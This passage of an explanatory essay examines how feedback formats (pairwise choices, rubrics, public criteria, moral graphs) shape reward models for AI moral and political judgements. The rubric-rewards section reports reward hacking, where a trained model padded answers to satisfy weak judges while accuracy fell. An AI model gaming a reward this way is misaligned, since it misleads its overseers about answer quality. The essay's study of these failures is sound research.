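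The test treats equal effort for both sides as the ideal. This suits disagreements about values, but if the evidence clearly favours one side, a pair of honest replies might differ in strength and lose marks for it. Axios quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". According to Fortune, Claude's system prompt tells it to avoid unsolicited political opinions, and Anthropic has trained it not to imply that one ideology is superior. The test therefore partly measures how well Anthropic's models follow the company's own policy.

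The grader gives a probability that a pair of detailed essays is even-handed, and Anthropic converts it to a single yes or no at a threshold of 0.5. A pair scored 0.51 therefore counts the same as one scored 0.99.

The result also depends on the grader. In its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic describes regrading replies to 250 of the prompts with GPT-5 instead of Claude. The two graders differed most on Llama 4, which had the lowest score in Anthropic's published comparison. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one reply said only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed about it. Claude marked such pairs down because that reply hadn't done what the user asked.

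## Formats that record reasons, conditions and several criteria

When researchers sort free text into categories, someone other than the respondent decides what the answer meant. Some newer formats ask respondents directly for details such as why they chose a reply, which criteria matter to them, or when their answer would change. They all record more than a click does, but much of the extra information never reaches the model.

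### Feedback in ordinary language

PRISM's participants rated the importance of general qualities, such as factuality and creativity, before they talked to any model. After each conversation, they wrote a few sentences of open feedback. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, October 2026) compared both kinds of statement with the ratings that 1,396 of these people gave to 29,347 replies.

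Length had the strongest link with the ratings, although the survey had no question about it. Among replies to the same prompt, one a standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher on the 100-point scale, after controlling for which model wrote it and for other features of the text. Lists and headings were associated with scores 1.93 points higher, and the language of refusals and disclaimers with scores 2.14 points lower.

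People's stated priorities matched their ratings under only one of the two ways the researchers measured each quality. The first used simple features of the text, such as counts of numbers and capitalised words for factuality. People who said factuality mattered more to them did not clearly reward those features more, and the average association across seven qualities was close to zero. The second measured each model's factuality by how factual other participants had found it. On this measure, people did give relatively higher ratings to models that were strong on the qualities they had prioritised. The priorities were therefore informative, but a developer couldn't have applied them by guessing which text features indicate factuality.

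The written feedback showed what the importance ratings had missed, that people who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight. This held even when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations. The estimate implies that someone who asked for brevity in all their other conversations would have no preference for longer replies, but this is an extrapolation, because hardly anyone asked that often. Strangely, requests about length did not predict the weight people gave it in the same conversation.

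Free text takes work to use because someone has to find the requests in it. Chen and colleagues used keyword rules, and about three-quarters of the requests they flagged were real. But an independent coder's sample suggests that the rules caught only about a fifth of all requests about length, since many were indirect, such as asking for more examples. A language model would probably catch more. Adding a person's feedback from other conversations to a model trained on everyone's ratings helped very little. The model's accuracy at predicting which of two replies the person preferred rose by 0.13 percentage points, from 65.8%. Using a better general model, with no personal information, raised accuracy by 1.11 percentage points.

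### Separate scores for separate criteria

A form can also ask for a separate score for each quality, as PRISM did when it asked people for seven scores on the reply they liked best. Separate scores can show that a reply was safe but unhelpful, which a single score can't. They take longer to give, and they may overlap more than they seem to. When Chen and colleagues averaged people's scores for each of the 21 models, the averages for different qualities had a mean correlation of 0.92. Better models may be better at everything, or a good overall impression may raise every score. Some of the difference between qualities was real, because it still matched people's priorities after the researchers removed what the seven scores had in common.

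When people chose their own conversation topics, they answered "N/A" 21% of the time on whether a reply reflected their values and 19% on whether it covered several viewpoints. Those two qualities are the least likely to apply to an everyday request, so people seem to have used the option sensibly. Training on a single number still requires combining the scores, and a weighted sum brings back the trade-offs between criteria discussed earlier.

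### From a written reason to a reward

Suppose a labeller compares the two replies about the widow, picks "Say nothing, it would only hurt her", and writes, "She hasn't asked. If she does, he owes her the truth." An ordinary reward model learns only which reply the labeller preferred, because the written reason is stored but not used in training.

A *rubric*, a list of criteria for scoring a reply, can bring more of the reason into training. Someone, often another language model, might turn the labeller's view into three criteria with weights:

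- advises him not to raise the affair himself (5);
- tells him to be honest if she asks (5);
- acknowledges that either choice leaves something to regret (2).

A judge model then decides whether a reply meets each criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula for turning these verdicts into a reward:

$$R = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right).$$

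Here *s* is 1 if the reply meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is the criterion's weight, which is negative for behaviour to avoid. The clip turns any total below 0 into 0. "Say nothing, it would only hurt her" meets only the first criterion and gets a reward of 5/12, or 0.42. A reply telling the man to be honest if she asks, and otherwise to do as he likes, also gets 0.42. The training program then treats the two replies as equally good. It typically makes a reply more likely if its reward is above the average for other replies to the same prompt.

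The single number does less harm here than in the pairwise comparison. A reply that states both halves of the condition earns 0.83, so a model that happens to write such a reply will learn to write more of them. Most of the loss happens earlier, when someone chooses the criteria, because anything they leave out has no effect on the reward.

### Rubric rewards in 2025 and 2026

Reinforcement learning works well in mathematics and programming, where software can check answers. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats this check as a rubric with one criterion, and rubrics with more criteria extend the method to questions without a checkable answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this work, reports that rubrics also help when answers can be checked, for instance by penalising bad reasoning that reaches the right answer.

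Rubrics written for a particular prompt seem to work better than general ones. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that judges using coarse rubrics often marked both good and bad answers as meeting the criteria, which produced ties. Writing a rubric for every prompt by hand would be slow, so developers generate many automatically. *RubricHub* (2026) contains about 110,000 questions with rubrics, and those for medicine and writing average more than 30 criteria each.

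Even a long rubric can omit what matters. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions with rubrics from that collection. One judge model provided the rewards during training, and three stronger models checked its verdicts afterwards. With a weak judge, the rewards kept rising, but the stronger models' scores improved much less. By the end of the medical run, all three stronger models rejected 65% of the criteria that the weak judge had newly credited, up from 39% at the start. With a strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

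The strong judge didn't solve the problem of missing criteria. The checking models preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but preferred the answers from before training when they judged without it. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Rubrics that mainly reward the presence of particular content encourage a model to add material, and these rubrics apparently contained too little to discourage padding or false claims. The rubric again excludes some criteria, and training makes this worse because it keeps moving the model towards whatever the rubric rewards.

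The judges' mistakes also pose a problem for anyone who wants to reward conditional advice. In 32.9% of the wrongly credited cases, a criterion required two things and the judge accepted one. In another 16.6%, the answer made the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualification. A judge might therefore decide that a reply that only advises silence meets the criterion "advises silence unless she asks". These were medical and scientific answers, so the rates for moral advice could be quite different.

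Splitting the condition into two criteria makes each easier to check, but lets a reply that gives only half the advice earn half the points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes an alternative that groups criteria and awards the points only if all of them are met. In the widow's case, the judge would still check the two halves separately, but a reply that met only one would earn nothing. That seems the better design for a condition, though it also gives a model no credit for partial progress.

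Other remedies change the rubric or how training uses it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria during scoring so that the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. This may reduce gaming, but it can't supply criteria missing from the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before training starts, while *MetaRubric* (2026) adapts the rubric during training. Adapting it during training is more likely to catch faults that appear only once a model is being trained on the reward. *MetaRubric* also tells the model that writes the first rubric to "Preserve conditions, quantities, negations, and uncertainty", which is sensible advice for moral criteria too.

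### Criteria written by the public

Developers can ask the public to write the criteria. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), people used an online platform to contribute to a list of principles, and developers then trained a model to follow it. The process produced the principle "The AI should always do the right thing". General principles like this are easy to agree with but can be hard to apply.

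For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ. They ranked four replies to each prompt, explained their ranking in writing, and rated and wrote criteria for a good reply. OpenAI then compared their rankings with those of a model applying its Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time.

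The written explanations influenced the rules rather than a reward. In one procedure, a model read the rankings and explanations where participants disagreed with the Spec, proposed changes to it, and tested whether each change brought the Spec's rankings closer to the participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher proposed the changes and a model judged whether the participants' explanations supported them. The researcher sometimes noticed what the automatic procedure missed, such as how much people wanted a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI adopted some proposals and rejected or postponed others. It didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

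In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released the criteria from that study as a dataset. For each prompt, people rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria. The full version keeps criteria that conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid religious commentary unless the user requests it, and another is to include relevant Islamic context.

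The full version's score weights each criterion by its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average gets a weight of 10. Nobody else saw the criteria people added, so each of those was rated only by its author, and a rating of 9 gives it a weight of 9. One person's criterion can therefore count for nearly as much as one that 16 people rated as moderately important.

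A shorter version keeps up to four popular, compatible criteria per prompt and weights them equally. In the Senegal example, it drops both criteria about religion. On a question about universal basic income, the full version includes one criterion about giving arguments on both sides and another about taking a clear, one-sided stance, but the short version covers only pros and cons. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views in their sample. The cleaning may also have lost some views, since it removed criteria that a language model flagged as contradictory, such as "be neutral and take a position on one side". The person who wrote that may have wanted a fair summary followed by a conclusion.

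In a follow-up, 982 people ranked new replies to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time. The full version matched the group's combined ranking on 75% of pairs and the short version on 76%, so the extra criteria did not help predict that ranking. They are useful instead for showing what people disagreed about, which the short version was designed to remove.

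Hitzig and colleagues present the scores mainly as a diagnostic tool and warn that training on them could encourage wordy replies that address the criteria only superficially. Mahmoud and colleagues found much the same effect with other rubrics a few months later.

### Moral graphs

A list of criteria doesn't show which should take priority when two of them conflict. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposed recording this in a *moral graph*. Its points are values, and an arrow between two values means most participants who were asked considered one wiser than the other in a particular context.

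The method starts with a chatbot interview in which people choose a difficult request, such as a Christian girl asking for advice about an abortion, and explain what a model should consider when answering it. If someone replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks about choices they have made and what they paid attention to when making them. It then writes a "values card", which the person can edit. A card lists concrete things to look for, so "honesty" might become one card about admitting the limits of one's evidence and another about speaking sincerely when it is hard.

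To compare two cards, participants read a story in which a fictional person moves from one value to the other, and answer yes, no or not sure to whether that person became wiser. One value counts as wiser than another if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other, because the wiser value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with something else.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 people chosen to represent the US by age, sex and politics, producing a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows. Participants took a median of 15 minutes, and 89% thought their own value ended up in a fair position. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm in which support from a highly ranked value counts for more. In the abortion case, the value most often expressed by women who had had or considered an abortion rose in this ranking as more people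 took part, but fell slightly under a simple vote count. This is some evidence that the method can find relevant experience without anyone choosing experts beforehand, though it comes from a single value.

The stories are the weakest part of the method. GPT-4 was told to write them so that each change of values looked like a plausible gain in wisdom, and people may have agreed because the story was persuasive. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that this bias needs study. One test would be to give another group a story in which the same person moves in the opposite direction. If people approved of both changes, the arrow between the two values would be very weak evidence that one is wiser than the other.

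The graph can leave two values unconnected, which suits values that can't be compared. But a missing arrow could also mean that people disagreed or that nobody compared the two. The researchers also left out conflicts they couldn't resolve, about 4% of cases. To train a model, they suggested finding the top-ranked value for each context and having people or a model rate how well replies follow it. The context would still affect training, but each reply would again get a single score.

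They left the training for later work. In 2024 Klingefjord and Edelman's organisation, the Meaning Alignment Institute, released a small model trained on invented conversations about difficult questions (*WiseLLama-8B*). The model marks passages in its replies with the situation and the consideration behind them. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord had planned an academic paper and an evaluation by crowd workers, but the grant's final report gives no results, and the model has no accompanying paper. It is therefore still unknown whether people prefer a model trained this way.

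### A redesigned form for the widow's case

A form for a single moral judgement can combine parts of several of these methods without requiring a full interview. A person or model would complete the fields below in order.

| Field | Permitted answers | Answer in the widow's case | Evidence for the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Free text | "She hasn't asked, and it would hurt her. If she asks, he should be honest. He may regret either choice." | Helped small models on non-moral tasks |
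| Verdict | Wrong, acceptable, depends, incomparable, cannot say | Depends | Tests of neutral options, but not of this set |
| Condition | Free text or empty | She asks about it | Only plausible; moral graphs record contexts in a similar way |
| Verdict if the condition holds | Wrong, acceptable or empty | Acceptable | Only plausible |
| Verdict if it doesn't | Wrong, acceptable or empty | Wrong | Only plausible |

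The reason comes first so that it can influence the verdict. The free text also records the regret, which has no other place in the form. Ray compared similar arrangements on four small models. The models answered 26.8% of questions correctly when the schema accepted only an answer, 36.5% when it also had a field for the reasoning, and 40.7% when they solved the problem freely and then put the answer into the schema. The tasks were ones such as arithmetic and tracking objects, with only 20 examples of each kind per model. In moral cases, explaining first changes some verdicts, but not necessarily for the better.

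The form has to define when each neutral verdict applies. "Depends" is only for respondents who can name the fact that would settle the matter, "incomparable" is for cases where the facts are clear but the two sides can't be weighed against each other, and "cannot say" covers every other neutral case. Software can reject a "depends" that has no condition, or that gives the same verdict whether or not the condition holds, but it can't check whether the condition is the real reason. Models may also use these options too rarely or too often, as they do with simpler ones.

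A deployed system could respond differently to each answer. After "depends", it could ask the man whether his friend has raised the subject. After "incomparable", it could set out both sides, and after "cannot say", it could pass the case to a person. An answer of "wrong" would not have shown that any of these steps was needed.

In training, developers could put the condition in the prompt. They would split the widow's case into two examples, marking honesty as better when the prompt says she has asked and silence as better when it says she hasn't. A reward model scores a reply to a particular prompt, so even an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can learn both preferences. Developers could leave incomparable cases out of the comparisons, as in the early film-clip study, but keep their labels to see which values conflict. These uses are plausible, but they need testing against a simple choice on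 the same cases.

### The case for simple formats

Choosing between two replies takes seconds, while the moral-graph interview took 15 minutes and about 35,000 tokens of model input and output per person. For the same money, a developer could collect simple choices from far more people or about far more situations. A large sample of simple answers may represent the public better than a small sample of careful ones, especially if busy people are the first to give up on a long form.

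Simple answers are also easier to compare. If two models answer the same forced choice, anyone can see whether they agree, and a researcher can repeat the question next year. Two free-text conditions might express the same thing in different words, so comparing them takes another judge, who will make mistakes. The keyword rules in the PRISM study missed most requests about something as concrete as length, and conditions such as "she asks" and "she already suspects" would be harder to classify.

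People disagree about which kind of format is easier to audit. Anyone with the data can recount a set of votes, whereas the short version of *CoVal* depends on language models that decided which criteria were unclear, repetitive or in conflict. But Klingefjord and colleagues argue that votes are opaque, because nobody can see which value a labeller was applying. A recount can show whether a developer added up the answers correctly, while written criteria show what the developer is rewarding. For example, *CoVal* gives a model credit for encouraging a parent to express unconditional love to their child, whatever the child's sexual orientation. A critic who thinks a model shouldn't give that advice can remove the criterion and see whether the ranking of models changes.

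The strongest argument for simplicity is that people can invent reasons. Wu's participants justified replies they had rejected, and people who are required to give an explanation will give one whether or not it influenced their choice. In PRISM, people's ratings of why they chose a reply closely followed the qualities they saw in it, but were only weakly related to its length, which had the strongest link with their scores. Chen and colleagues point out that the reasons can still be true. Someone can honestly choose a reply for being informative without noticing that its length made it seem so. But a developer who turned those reasons directly into a rubric would leave out length, the best predictor of the scores.

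The same doubt applies to a model's reasons, even when they come before the verdict. A developer could test this by changing the stated condition and checking whether the verdict changes. If the verdict is still that telling the widow is wrong, even after she has asked, then the condition recorded in the field did not affect it.

Developers could use the long form for a small random share of cases and a simple choice for the rest. If the long form almost never produces "depends" or "incomparable" on some kind of question, and its verdicts match the simple choices, the simple format is probably good enough there. If one condition keeps appearing in the long-form answers, developers can add it to the question.
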